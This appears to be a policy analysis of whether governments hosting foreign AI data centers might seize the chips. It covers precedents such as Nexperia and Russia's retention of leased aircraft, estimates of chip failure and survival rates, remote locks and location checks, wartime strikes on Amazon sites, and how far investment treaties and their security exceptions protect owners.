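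By late 2026 Wingtech and Nexperia had each gone to court in its own country. In Wingtech's suit for 8 billion yuan in damages, a Chinese court had frozen shareholdings worth about 2.14 billion yuan in five of Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries (Evertiq, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million*, 2026). Nexperia was demanding $2 billion from Wingtech and three others, which it accused of building a rival supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026).

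On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to drop two of its claims in China. Wingtech puts the maximum fines at €300 million. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) also describes a proposal that Wingtech attributes to the court's appointees, under which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take a controlling stake in the rest. Wingtech called this "expropriation". The appointees deny that they are trying to expropriate anyone or preparing to sell a majority, but the court has allowed them to look for investors. Wingtech has said it will appeal.

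After 14 months, the owner still has title to its shares, the Chinese plants and a claim for damages, but it has no control over the rest of the company. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), though the loss of control may not be the only cause.

Germany had done something similar in 2022, when it put the German subsidiaries of the Russian energy companies Gazprom and Rosneft under a state trustee to protect fuel supplies. The Dutch and German cases suggest that governments that are not authoritarian also take control of foreign companies, even in countries that have independent courts and depend heavily on foreign investment.

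### How bargaining power shifts after construction

Before a company builds a plant abroad, it can choose among countries, and governments compete for the investment with tax breaks, permits and cheap power. Once the plant is built, the company cannot move it, so the government can ask for more. In the 1970s, the economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain, because the original deal goes out of date as soon as the investor has spent the money.

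The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *AI Data Center Buildout*, applies the same reasoning to AI. A large site depends on a particular grid connection, water system, tax arrangement and set of permits, and much of the equipment has little other use once installed. So the owner of a campus worth billions generally has to stay and negotiate, whereas a software company can move its staff or workloads. The firm sees the same pattern in mining, telecommunications, utilities and renewable energy, where investors have already fought major treaty disputes with host states.

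Quinn Emanuel sells advice on such disputes, so it has reason to stress the danger. More importantly, most of the dangers it lists, such as higher taxes, withdrawn permits and less favorable power terms, fall well short of seizure. A government that can raise the price of electricity every year would lose that income if it took the site, and would collect the value of the equipment only once. The obsolescing bargain is therefore good evidence that hosts will impose worse terms on data center owners, but much weaker evidence that they will take the chips.

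Bargaining power between owner and host also changes differently over time for a data center than for a mine or a power station. Most of the money in a data center goes into computing equipment, which owners have to replace every few years to keep up, and the supplier can refuse each new order. An owner who has put up the building and installed one generation of chips is exposed to seizure, but the host still wants the next generation.

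Suppose a host seizes 2% of the world's AI compute and the world total doubles every year. If the host can't add any more, its share falls to 1% after one year and 0.25% after three. The chips still run at their old speed, which is enough for some purposes. But a host that wants to stay near the frontier benefits from a seizure for perhaps a year or two, then falls further behind with each shipment it does not receive.

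Oil is the usual comparison, and it is useful mainly for how it differs from AI compute. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares companies that sell "sovereign AI" to governments today with American and British oil companies in the Middle East in the twentieth century. The oil companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights over land in the producing countries. In the 1970s, as governments nationalized their oil, new kinds of contract replaced the concessions. Even with formal control, a state without the expertise to scrutinize a company's operations might have no more than "token authority" over it, according to one assessment the paper quotes.

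That warning applies to data centers too, but the economics are mostly different because, as Yew and colleagues note, oil companies came to a country for something in its ground, while AI companies bring the resource with them. Nationalizing an oil field gives a government oil for decades, and companies that want some must eventually deal with that government again. Seizing a data center gives it one batch of aging hardware, and the company can build its next site in another country.

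In one respect, though, chips are a more tempting target than oil. Oil earns a government very little until someone buys it, so foreign buyers can punish a nationalization by refusing to buy. A government that seizes chips can use all of the computing at home, for its army or its own AI developers, so a boycott of the output would not matter.

| Asset | Can the owner remove it in time? | How long is it useful to the host? | What must still come from abroad? |
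|---|---|---|---|
| Oil field | No | Decades | Expertise, and buyers for most of the oil |
| Leased airliner | Yes, if it flies out before the border closes | Many years, with maintenance | Spare parts |
| Factory in an international chain | Partly, by moving machines, money and know-how | Years | Materials and work from the company's other plants |
| AI data center | Data and models yes, most chips no | A few years near the frontier, longer for lesser uses | New chips and often software |

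Airliners are probably the best guide of the three. Like AI chips, they are expensive, portable in principle and dependent on foreign suppliers. A country can run airliners for years after the suppliers leave. In its June 2022 plan, Russia expected at least 70% of the foreign fleet to be flying at the end of 2025. However, an old airliner carries as many passengers as it did when new, and airlines, unlike operators of AI chips, do not have to keep pace with rivals who double their capacity every year. Spare parts are a problem for both airliners and chips, and chips may also have remote locks.

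### How likely a seizure is

The London trial produced an unusual piece of evidence: a price. The insurers compared what different kinds of cover would have cost AerCap for one year and $100 million of aircraft. Insurance against being unable to repossess an aircraft would have cost about $900,000, based on an indicative quote that AerCap had received. If an insurer only wanted to break even, and if every claim were for the full amount, that price would imply

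$900,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.9% a year,

or one loss in about 110 years. Insurers also have to cover their costs and make a profit, so their real estimate was probably lower. A single quote for aircraft is a crude basis for judging data centers, but it at least comes from people who stood to lose money if they were wrong.

Insurance premiums can badly misstate the risk of seizure. AerCap's contingent war-risk cover, which Mr Justice Butcher ordered the insurers to pay out on, cost $1,868 a year to insure $100 million. At that price, an insurer breaks even if it pays in full about once every 53,500 years. The premium was low partly because the cover applied only when the airline's own insurance did not pay. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone who set it had thought seriously about a government keeping a whole fleet.

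The record of no seizures at AI data centers is reassuring but short. Suppose 30 countries have each hosted foreign-owned AI chips for three years, giving 90 country-years without a seizure. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*, which here is 3/90, or about 3% a year. The record therefore rules out routine seizures, but it is too short to distinguish an annual risk of 3% from one of 0.03%.

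An average rate can also be much lower than the risk in the worst years, when a limit on AI chips still has to hold. If the 0.9% is accurate and seizures happen only in severe crises, the chance of a seizure in a crisis year is 9% for a host that spends one year in ten in crisis, and 45% for a host that spends one year in fifty. A low average therefore does not refute the seizure argument, which is about crisis years.

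Seizures also come in clusters. Russia used a single resolution, on one day, to keep aircraft belonging to many different owners. Insurers and the parties to a treaty therefore cannot treat 20 sites in one country as 20 separate risks.

But the famous cases also make the danger look greater than it is. People study the aircraft and Nexperia cases because the state acted. Crises in which a government left foreign property alone are much more common, but they lead to no judgments and few headlines. For example, none of the countries where Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in March 2026 is known to have taken over a site.

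Russia and the Netherlands both acted to keep something that their economies already used and that seemed about to disappear. Neither was trying to gain a new ability, as a state attempting breakout would be. Governments at war have taken property for that purpose, for instance by requisitioning merchant ships for military transport. But the two recent cases are better evidence for a different danger, that a host will seize a foreign-owned data center because its hospitals, banks or ministries depend on it and the owner is about to switch it off.

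Fear for their reputation holds most governments back, and its effect is visible even among those that acted. Karremans denied a takeover, and Savelyev denied an expropriation. The Netherlands suspended its order after 50 days, while Chinese export controls were disrupting car plants in neighboring countries. A government that took a foreign AI cluster would risk its next shipment of chips, and every other foreign investor in the country would notice. This is a strong deterrent for a host still expecting large deliveries.

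The deterrent against seizure is much weaker for a host that has already been cut off. By March 10, 2022, Russia could expect no new Western aircraft and had little good will left to protect. Putin told a meeting on March 31 that Russia should assume no cooperation with its former partners in the near future. By keeping the Western aircraft it already had, Russia lost fairly little that sanctions had not already taken.

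The home state's main threat against a host that might seize chips is to stop supplying them. Once the home state carries out that threat, the host has less to lose by taking the chips already in its territory. The risk of seizure is therefore likely to be highest just after the home state bans exports or orders its companies to leave, and lowest while the host is still waiting for the next delivery.

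## Whether seized chips would work for the state that took them

If a seizure is most likely just after the home state cuts off supplies, the host would have to run the data center alone. The owner would probably have withdrawn its engineers, and the manufacturer would have stopped sending parts and updates. Russia kept its airliners flying in that position because its airlines already employed the pilots and mechanics, but a host that seizes 100,000 AI chips may not have a comparable workforce.

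### What a cluster needs to keep running

A cluster is a large group of chips joined by a fast network so that they can work on one job. The table covers the hardest case for the host state, a site that the foreign owner built and runs. If a local operator ran the site, the host could more easily get the staff, software and credentials it needs.

| Need | What the host has after a seizure | How it could fill the gap |
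|---|---|---|
| Power | The grid and the generators on site | Usually no gap |
| Cooling | The installed plant and local water | Local engineers, though some parts come from abroad |
| Network | Cables and switches inside the site, and domestic lines | Most uses don't need links abroad |
| Staff | Local technicians, if they stay | Hire or conscript others, who need time to learn |
| Spare parts | Whatever is in the storeroom | Strip parts from failed machines |
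| Firmware | The versions already installed | It can't, because fixes come from the vendor |
| Management software | Perhaps a copy on site | Build a replacement, partly from free software |
| Access credentials | None, unless local staff hold them | Depends on how well the owner secured the machines |

Power is the easiest input for a host state to control. After an Iranian strike set fire to an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates on March 1, 2026, the fire department shut off both the power and the generators. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn them back on, according to a status update quoted by 404 Media. Keeping a cluster supplied with power takes more skill than cutting it off. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes tens of thousands of chips pausing or restarting together, instantly changing the site's power demand by tens of megawatts. A grid operator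 that had never worked with the owner would have to learn to absorb those swings.

A government that seized chips for its own army or ministries could run them without any foreign connection, so it would be less vulnerable to damaged international cables than a cloud company would. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* recounts how damage to four undersea cables in the Red Sea in 2024 disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Disruption like that would be a serious problem for a cloud company with customers on all three continents.

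Staff are a bigger problem, especially in the Gulf. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15% of the AI talent in the UAE studied there, compared with over half in Saudi Arabia and over 90% in Israel. A seizure would give foreign engineers a good reason to leave.

Firmware is the low-level software built into chips, drives and network cards. Its bugs can be serious, and normally only the vendor can fix them. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a firmware bug left some solid-state drives on one of Meta's clusters unable to write data. A host state that seized a cluster could take such drives out of service, but it normally couldn't fix firmware bugs in the hardware it kept using.

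Management software assigns work to machines and detects failures. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta checks every machine every five minutes and removes any that fail, because one bad machine can stop a job that uses thousands of chips. A host could install the underlying scheduler, Slurm, which is free software, but the checks and repair routines around it take longer to build. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of up to about 2,000 new accelerators whose availability rose from 86.3% in the first month to 98.3% in the last as its operators automated fault handling. A competent host could probably make similar improvements, but availability would be low in the first months.

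None of this helps a host that lacks the administrators' passwords and keys, because it can't log in to give the machines work. Someone who physically holds an ordinary server can usually regain use of it without the password, but an owner that planned for seizure may have made that much harder. The credentials row can therefore matter more than all the others.

### Chips without models

A host that gets the machines running may still have nothing valuable to run on them. A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. An owner with a few hours' warning can delete the weight files on site and keep copies at home. Brookings lists weights and chips as separate assets that an attacker might want. Amodei's worry that a host might use the AI inside a data center applies only if the host gets both the chips and the weights.

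The host could fall back on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose open models compete with the leading American ones. A government could use such a model for translation, programming or intelligence analysis soon after seizing the chips. Training a new frontier model would also take data, experienced researchers and a lot of time, and few hosts of foreign data centers have all three.

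A state that seized chips suddenly might get the model weights before the owner could delete them. Some Nvidia chips offer "confidential computing", which is meant to hide code and data even from the people who run the machine. But Scher and Thiergart doubted that existing chips were secure enough against a well-resourced state (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024), and a host that has seized the hardware can try to break its protections for as long as it likes.

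Losing the model weights could hurt the owner more than losing the chips, since a copied model doesn't wear out. But the weights don't affect a count of compute, because 100,000 seized chips count the same toward a limit whether or not a frontier model comes with them.

### How many chips would survive

Chips fail, and a host under an embargo can't buy new ones. No one has published a record of a large AI cluster running for years without spare parts, so any estimate of how long seized chips would last has to start from records of ordinary training runs. Those are mostly records of interruptions, many of which don't damage the chip.

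*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs in which the job stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Meta attributed 148 of the stops to faulty GPUs and 72 to their high-bandwidth memory. If each of those 220 faults had permanently cost one chip, the annual loss would have been

(220 ÷ 16,000) × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9%.

Meta's newer figures give two more estimates, which differ. Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate with 100,000 GPUs at one every 18 minutes, or about 29,200 a year. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, they traced 30% of the interruptions to GPU computing faults and high-bandwidth memory. If the larger cluster has the same mix, it would lose about 8,800 chips a year, again close to 9%. But the smaller job had only 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, with eight chips to a server and the same 30% share, 100,000 chips would have about 3,200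 losses a year, or 3%.

Failure rates reported by other operators vary more widely. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) follows 128 older Nvidia V100 chips through a year of continuous use. Of the 58 incidents, eight required new hardware, and only one of those required a new GPU. That is a loss of about 1% of the GPUs, though a single failure is very weak evidence. By contrast, *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month on its AI infrastructure and that many cases needed repair by the vendor.

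We can use these rates to estimate how many chips would survive if the rate stayed constant, every counted fault permanently disabled exactly one chip, and the host had no spares or outside repair. A cluster of 100,000 chips with an annual loss rate *r* would then have 100,000 × (1 − *r*)^*t* left after *t* years. For the monthly rates, *t* is in months.

| Permanent loss | Taken from | Chips left after one year | After two years |
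|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | *DumpsterCluster* | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| 3% a year | Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs | 97,000 | 94,100 |
| 9% a year | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 91,000 | 82,800 |
| 2% a month | IBM's lower figure | 78,500 | 61,600 |
| 5% a month | IBM's higher figure | 54,000 | 29,200 |

The two IBM rows are probably far too pessimistic, because they count every hardware failure as a dead chip. Even the 9% row may be too high. *Leto* (2026) cites production data from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which 22.7% of training failures needed only a restart on the same hardware, and a study of 256 GPUs in which 73% did. Applying those shares to GPU faults is crude, because they cover failures of every kind, but it would reduce the 9% to roughly 2.5% to 7%.

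Some anecdotal evidence also supports the lower rates. In a blog post on how long these chips last, Goedecke cites an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, or under 4% a year. He also notes that the American supercomputer Summit ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and he found no sign that it had needed a second set.

Newer chips may be less durable. According to *Leto*, uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent per GPU on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. An annual loss of 3% to 9% still seems the most reasonable estimate, and would leave the host with about 83,000 to 94,000 working chips after two years.

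However, a failed GPU can make the working ones in its server unusable. AI servers typically hold eight GPUs. If GPUs failed at 9% a year and each failure disabled the whole server, 47% of servers (0.91^8) would still work after one year and 22% after two. The host can avoid most of that loss by combining working GPUs from damaged servers, or by giving damaged servers smaller jobs. Both take technicians who know the equipment, so the supply of skilled staff could matter more than the chips' failure rate.

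The network should hold up better. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switches failed each month, and 0.051% of those switches had critical errors or crashed. Both rates come to less than 1% a year.

The size of the job matters too. In ordinary training all the chips work in step, so one failure stops them all. Salpekar and colleagues found that restarting 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, that leaves

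8 ÷ 18 ≈ 44%

of the time for training. They raised this to 80% with a new method that lets the rest of the cluster carry on while one part recovers. A host without such software could split the cluster into three, since Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. Or it could use the chips to answer queries from a finished model, which doesn't require the whole cluster to work in step.

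Monitoring also affects how well seized chips would work. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,168 GPUs at the University of Illinois over 855 days. The average machine was available 99.5% of the time, but one memory error lasted 17 days because nothing alerted the staff to reset the GPU. The paper projects that a large system needs 5% to 20% more machines than it uses at any moment to cover failures. A host with no outside supply would have to take that reserve from the seized chips.

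Wear hardly matters in a six-month crisis. At a failure rate of 9% a year, the host would lose fewer than 5,000 of its 100,000 chips in that time. Over two years it might lose a sixth of them, but it would lose more ground from other countries adding new chips. Parties that fear a quick breakout therefore can't rely on a lack of spare parts to prevent it.

### Whether the owner could switch them off

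A remote lock would be a much stronger safeguard than wear, if chips had one. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in 2025 that its GPUs contain no kill switches or back doors. In December of that year it announced optional monitoring software that customers can install to see where their chips are. The software does not control the chips.

Governments have mostly wanted location checks to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorized places. It was still before Congress at the end of April 2026, according to Chatham House.

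Scher and Thiergart explain how to verify a chip's approximate location. Servers at known places send the chip a signal and time its reply, which it signs with a secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,500 kilometers away. Anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs better tamper protection than chips had when they wrote.

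Even a perfect location check would do little about seizure, because a chip in a Norwegian data center is still in Norway after the Norwegian government takes it. The check might usefully alert inspectors if the host moved the chips a long way or stopped them from replying, but it would not stop the chips from working.

Stopping seized chips requires a control that acts on the chips themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight treaty proposals and found kill switches in four and offline licensing in three. A kill switch shuts a chip down on command, so it works only if the command gets through. A licensed chip runs only while it holds a valid permit. Licensing works better against seizure because a host that cut the site off from the outside world would also cut off permit renewals. But customers would depend on whoever issues the permits, and a host government may refuse to let a data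 center open on those terms.

Such controls would take longer to develop if they had to withstand more determined attempts to break them. The notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that robust controls would take two to five years, while weaker versions could be ready in months. The notes report little progress since then. They also suggest that fitting controls to existing chips could take one to two years if an agency already tracks the chips. Scher and Thiergart think developers could design and test one type of control in under two years and then add it to chips already in use. This design attaches a secure processor to each chip, possibly inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it.

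These estimates are probably too optimistic for a seizure. The two-to-five-year figure assumes a state that might cheat in secret but would suffer badly if caught. A government that has openly seized a data center no longer has to hide anything and can assign its best engineers to the locks with no inspectors watching. Retrofitting also requires sending people into data centers on the host's territory, so the host would have to agree in advance.

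A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code, so taking the weapon isn't enough to use it. Chips are harder to protect this way. There are millions of them, and data center staff and software use credentials around the clock, whereas a weapon sits in storage and may never need its code. But a lock on chips doesn't have to last nearly as long. If it delayed the host state by a year, the chips would already have lost much of their value for frontier work, while a stolen warhead would still be as dangerous as before.

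In late 2026, the owner's main defenses are to cancel passwords, delete software and withdraw support, but it can't count on a lock built into the chip.

### Destruction instead of seizure

A crisis may also leave a data center useless to everyone, as the 2026 war between the United States and Iran showed. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut power, and fire suppression caused water damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Within days, Amazon warned that recovery would be "prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

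Iran hit an Amazon facility in Bahrain again in early April, and by then the company had classed its damaged sites as "hard down", according to Tom's Hardware (2026). A June 17 ceasefire collapsed in July. ICT Business, citing the conflict monitor ACLED, reports that the next attacks hit a site at Askar on July 18 and 21 and one at Zallaq on July 24, both in Bahrain. Satellite images from the European Space Agency supported Iran's claim to have damaged the two sites.

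In mid-September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon announced it could not restore the resources and data held only in one of its three UAE zones. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) also reports that the whole Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon was replacing the affected infrastructure. Most customers had moved elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach.

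The strikes hit general cloud sites that were not known to be large AI clusters, but they are a better guide than any training log to how a wartime host might lose its chips. A cluster that loses 9% of its chips a year takes more than seven years to shrink by half, whereas a few cheap drones can disable all of it in a morning.

An attacker can also take a large cluster offline without hitting the chips, by disabling its cooling, transformers or generators, as Brookings notes. A strike on a substation might idle the chips for months but leave them intact for whoever later restored the power. The host could try to protect seized chips by spreading them among smaller sites. Standalone GPUs such as the H100 are portable enough for smugglers to carry, according to Brookings. But each new site would need its own power and cooling, and the scattered chips would lose the fast network that let them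 work as one cluster.

The home state could carry out such an attack to deny the chips to the host. The notes on *If Anyone Builds It* treat this as a possible last resort against a country that keeps violating a treaty, and argue that concentrating chips in known places would make it easier. It is hard to imagine the United States bombing a data center in Norway, but much easier to imagine it bombing one in a country that had sided with an enemy in a war. So the hosts whose seizures would most alarm other countries are also the most likely to lose the chips before using them.

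An owner can do much of the same damage without violence by erasing the machines and sending the engineers home. But the owner needs warning to do this, such as the two weeks that companies leasing aircraft to Russian airlines had. If the first sign of a seizure is soldiers arriving, the owner can do only what its staff abroad can do over the network before the host cuts the connection.

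## What investment treaties protect

An owner whose chips are seized can still seek compensation from the host state. Customary international law obliges a state to pay for what it takes, but a company usually can't enforce that rule itself and has to persuade its own government to raise the matter. An investment treaty lets the company sue directly. In a bilateral treaty, two states promise to treat each other's investors fairly, and each agrees in advance to let an arbitral tribunal, a panel set up for the case, hear claims from the other's investors. The *International Investment Agreements Navigator*, a public database kept by the UN's trade and development body (UNCTAD), lists 2,235 bilateral treaties in force and another 421 agreements with investment provisions.

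The seizure argument assumes that investment treaties would not stop a host from taking the chips. That could be wrong if the compensation it owed were large and certain enough to deter it. Quinn Emanuel's guide to AI data centers covers these treaties in detail, but the law firm is paid to bring claims under them, so its account of the law is more dependable than its view of how much protection an owner gets.

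### From seizure to payment

Deutsche Telekom's claim against India gives an idea of how quickly treaty claims proceed. In February 2011 the Indian government cancelled a satellite contract held by Devas, an Indian company in which Deutsche Telekom owned about 20%. The date comes from the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Interim Award* (2017).

1. The owner checks that it can sue. It must be an investor from the other treaty state and hold an investment that the treaty covers. Many treaties cover shares, loans, land, equipment, permits and contracts, though the wording varies.
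2. It gives notice, and under many treaties it must then try to negotiate for some months. Deutsche Telekom filed its notice of arbitration in September 2013.
3. Each side appoints an arbitrator, and they agree on a third or let an outside body choose. In this case that took until April 2014.
4. The tribunal decides whether it may hear the case, whether the state broke the treaty and how much it owes. Deutsche Telekom's tribunal held its hearing in April 2016 and ruled against India in December 2017, but left the amount for a further round.
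5. The state pays, settles or fights the award in court.

By mid-2016, Deutsche Telekom was claiming about £5 million for its main law firm alone, and India was claiming about $2.6 million for its own. These sums are trivial compared with the value of a large AI cluster, and the delay matters more. Deutsche Telekom waited seven months after its notice to get a tribunal, so a host that wanted six months of computing could have finished before any arbitrator could object.

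How an award is enforced depends on which rules govern the case. Under the convention of the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group, courts in every member state must enforce payment of an ICSID award as if it were a final judgment of their own, without reviewing whether the tribunal got the law right. Other awards rely on the New York Convention of 1958, which has more than 170 members but lets courts refuse enforcement on a limited set of grounds, including public policy.

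Under either convention, the owner still has to find state assets to seize. State immunity generally protects property used for official functions, so the owner needs commercial assets in a country whose courts will cooperate. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman who won an award against Russia, spent over a decade trying to collect it and, according to Quinn Emanuel, recovered only part.

### The clauses an owner would rely on

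The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* (2016) reproduces Article 6 of the India–Mauritius treaty, a fairly typical expropriation clause. The article repeats the conditions that customary law sets for a taking and adds a rule for calculating compensation. The owner gets the market value just before the taking or just before news of it became public, whichever came first, plus interest. A later shortage that doubles the price of replacement chips would not normally raise the sum.

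The clause also covers measures with an equivalent effect, which lawyers call indirect expropriation. After local protests, Peru's government revoked a decree that a silver mine depended on, and the tribunal in *Bear Creek v. Peru* treated this as indirect expropriation even though nobody seized the mine. Forced administration of a data center could also qualify. A six-month requisition is a harder case, because the owner gets the chips back with much of their value left.

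Fair and equitable treatment is a looser standard and probably the more useful one. It generally requires a state to act openly and without arbitrariness, and to respect expectations it created through specific commitments. A company could use it against an order that fell well short of a taking, such as a ban on exporting servers. The Deutsche Telekom tribunal found that India had breached this standard and did not decide whether it had also expropriated anything, because a finding of expropriation would not have increased the damages. Written promises strengthen such a claim considerably. After Spain cut its renewable energy subsidies, foreign investors with individual assurances did better than those that had relied on the general law.

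Treaties usually also promise "full protection and security". Lawyers disagree about whether this covers only physical safety or legal security too, and the Deutsche Telekom tribunal did not decide the question. For a data center, the clause might matter if the police stood by while a crowd or a militia broke in. It would help much less if another country attacked with drones, because the owner would have to show that the host had failed to take reasonable care.

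The war-loss clause fits requisition most closely. The International Trade Administration (2023) publishes a version from a US trade agreement. It requires the host to provide "restitution, compensation, or both, as appropriate" if, during armed conflict or civil strife, the host's forces or authorities requisition an investment, or destroy it without military need.

This clause has two limits that matter for AI chips. It applies only in armed conflict or civil strife, so if a government requisitioned a cluster during a trade war, the owner would have to argue expropriation instead. It also requires compensation only for what the host's own forces do. When Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in the UAE and Bahrain, a clause like this would have required the two governments only to treat Amazon no worse than others in any relief they offered.

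Restitution would mean giving the chips back. Tribunals rarely order that, and under many American treaties a state that loses may pay money instead.

### When security excuses the host

A government that seizes AI chips in a crisis will almost certainly cite national security. Many treaties make an exception for a state's "essential security interests", and a host state that can rely on that exception may owe nothing. The tribunal in the Mauritian case against India had "no doubt" that a state that properly invokes such a clause is not liable for damages from then on, even if it keeps the property permanently. The state remains liable for any earlier breach.

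The wording decides how much the host has to prove.

| Exception covers | Example | What the host must show |
|---|---|---|
| Action "directed to" protecting essential security | India–Mauritius | A real link to essential security, but not that the action was necessary |
| Restrictions "to the extent necessary" to protect it | India–Germany | That security objectively required the measure, given the reasonable alternatives |
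| Measures the state itself "considers necessary" | US–Uruguay, US–Rwanda | Probably little more than good faith |

India has defended the same cancellation under the first two. Devas had leased capacity on two planned satellites from Antrix, the commercial arm of India's space agency, to offer broadband and video to mobile users. The lease gave it 70 MHz of S-band radio spectrum. On February 17, 2011, the cabinet's security committee decided to annul the deal, citing the needs of defense, paramilitary forces, railways, other public services and society. Antrix ended the contract eight days later.

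Three Mauritian companies that owned shares in Devas sued first. A majority of their tribunal accepted that part of the decision served essential security. The armed forces had asked for 17.5 MHz by 2012, another 40 by 2017 and another 50 by 2022, a total of 107.5 MHz, which was more than the 70 MHz Devas had. But the majority noted that governments grant their armed forces only part of what they request each year, and that India had not allocated even the first 17.5 MHz by 2015. Uses such as crop forecasting and rural communications did not count as essential security. The majority concluded that a reasonable allocation for security would not exceed 60% of Devas's spectrum, or 42 MHz, so India owed compensation for the other 40%.

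The 60% figure looks like a judgment rather than a calculation, and one arbitrator, David Haigh, rejected it. According to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), he argued that India's only settled aim was to get out of the contract as cheaply as possible, so nobody could say how much of the spectrum was needed for security.

The Deutsche Telekom tribunal agreed with Haigh. It had seen parts of documents that the other tribunal may not have had, and it applied the stricter German wording. It found that officials had also worried about press reports that Devas had got its spectrum too cheaply, and about penalties that Antrix would owe for late satellites. The committee had taken the spectrum from Devas without assigning it to the military, and ministries then argued for almost four years over what to do with it. The tribunal did not see how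 an essential need could wait that long. It refused to split the spectrum and rejected the security defense entirely.

A host that seized a data center could easily make a better case than India did. If it gave the whole cluster to its army in the first week, the owner could not argue that the purpose was undecided. But if it took the chips to keep banks and public services running, its purpose would be close to the "societal needs" that both tribunals refused to treat as essential security.

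Relying on investment treaties to make an AI limit safe is a problem because the host's excuse for not paying compensation is strongest after a military seizure, the kind other countries have most reason to fear. The owner is more likely to win compensation for a civilian seizure that threatens nobody.

American owners may have less protection than most. The Devas award quotes the US treaties with Uruguay and Rwanda, which let a state take measures it "considers necessary" for its own security. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging, because a tribunal has little room to review the state's decision. A host bound by such a treaty could use the clause to defend seizing American chips. The owner could reply that the war-loss clause would then be pointless, since armies nearly always requisition property for security reasons. A tribunal might accept this, but the exceptions in both treaties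 begin "Nothing in this Treaty shall be construed", which favors the host.

### Where the India awards stand

Almost 16 years after the cancellation, the investors are still trying to collect. The Mauritian claimants and their American partners won more than €195 million, according to Macfarlanes' *Devas v India*. In 2021 the High Court in London let them enforce the awards, but India claimed state immunity. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal held that India had not waived its immunity merely by ratifying the New York Convention. The High Court of Australia had reached the same conclusion on April 8, according to Palle's *Sovereign Immunity*. A separate English rule removes immunity from a state that has agreed in writing to arbitrate. The courts have yet to decide whether it applies, according to *English Court of Appeal confirms that ratification of the New York Convention* by White & Case,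 which represents India.

Deutsche Telekom has done somewhat better in the United States, but its case there is also unresolved. A federal court in Washington confirmed its award of $93.3 million plus interest in March 2024 (Chambers, *DC federal court emphatically confirms arbitration award in favor of Deutsche Telekom*). On October 3, 2025, the appeals court agreed that India had no immunity, as the company's own lawyers reported in Hughes Hubbard's *DC Circuit Rejects India’s Sovereign Immunity Defense in Enforcement of $174M Arbitration*. But the court also told the lower court to reconsider India's other defenses, including its argument that the dispute did not belong in arbitration (Simson 2025, *DC Circ. Nixes Enforcement Of $156M India Award*). By February 2026, India was again arguing that it had cancelled the deal for essential security reasons (Simson 2026, *India Looks To Nix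 $156M Deutsche Telekom Award Suit*).

Devas itself holds a separate commercial award against Antrix. In August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the confirmation of that award in *Devas Multimedia Private Ltd v Antrix Corp Ltd*. It left the lower court to decide what effect Indian proceedings to set the award aside should have.

### Testing coverage for a real pair of states

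None of these clauses helps an owner that no treaty covers. The United States has binding investment agreements with just over 50 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Investment Agreements (IIAs)* (2021). The United States appears to have no bilateral investment treaty with the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India or Malaysia. These gaps include countries where US companies are making large investments. Quinn Emanuel lists a $15.2 billion Microsoft investment in the UAE and a $15 billion Google site in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam.

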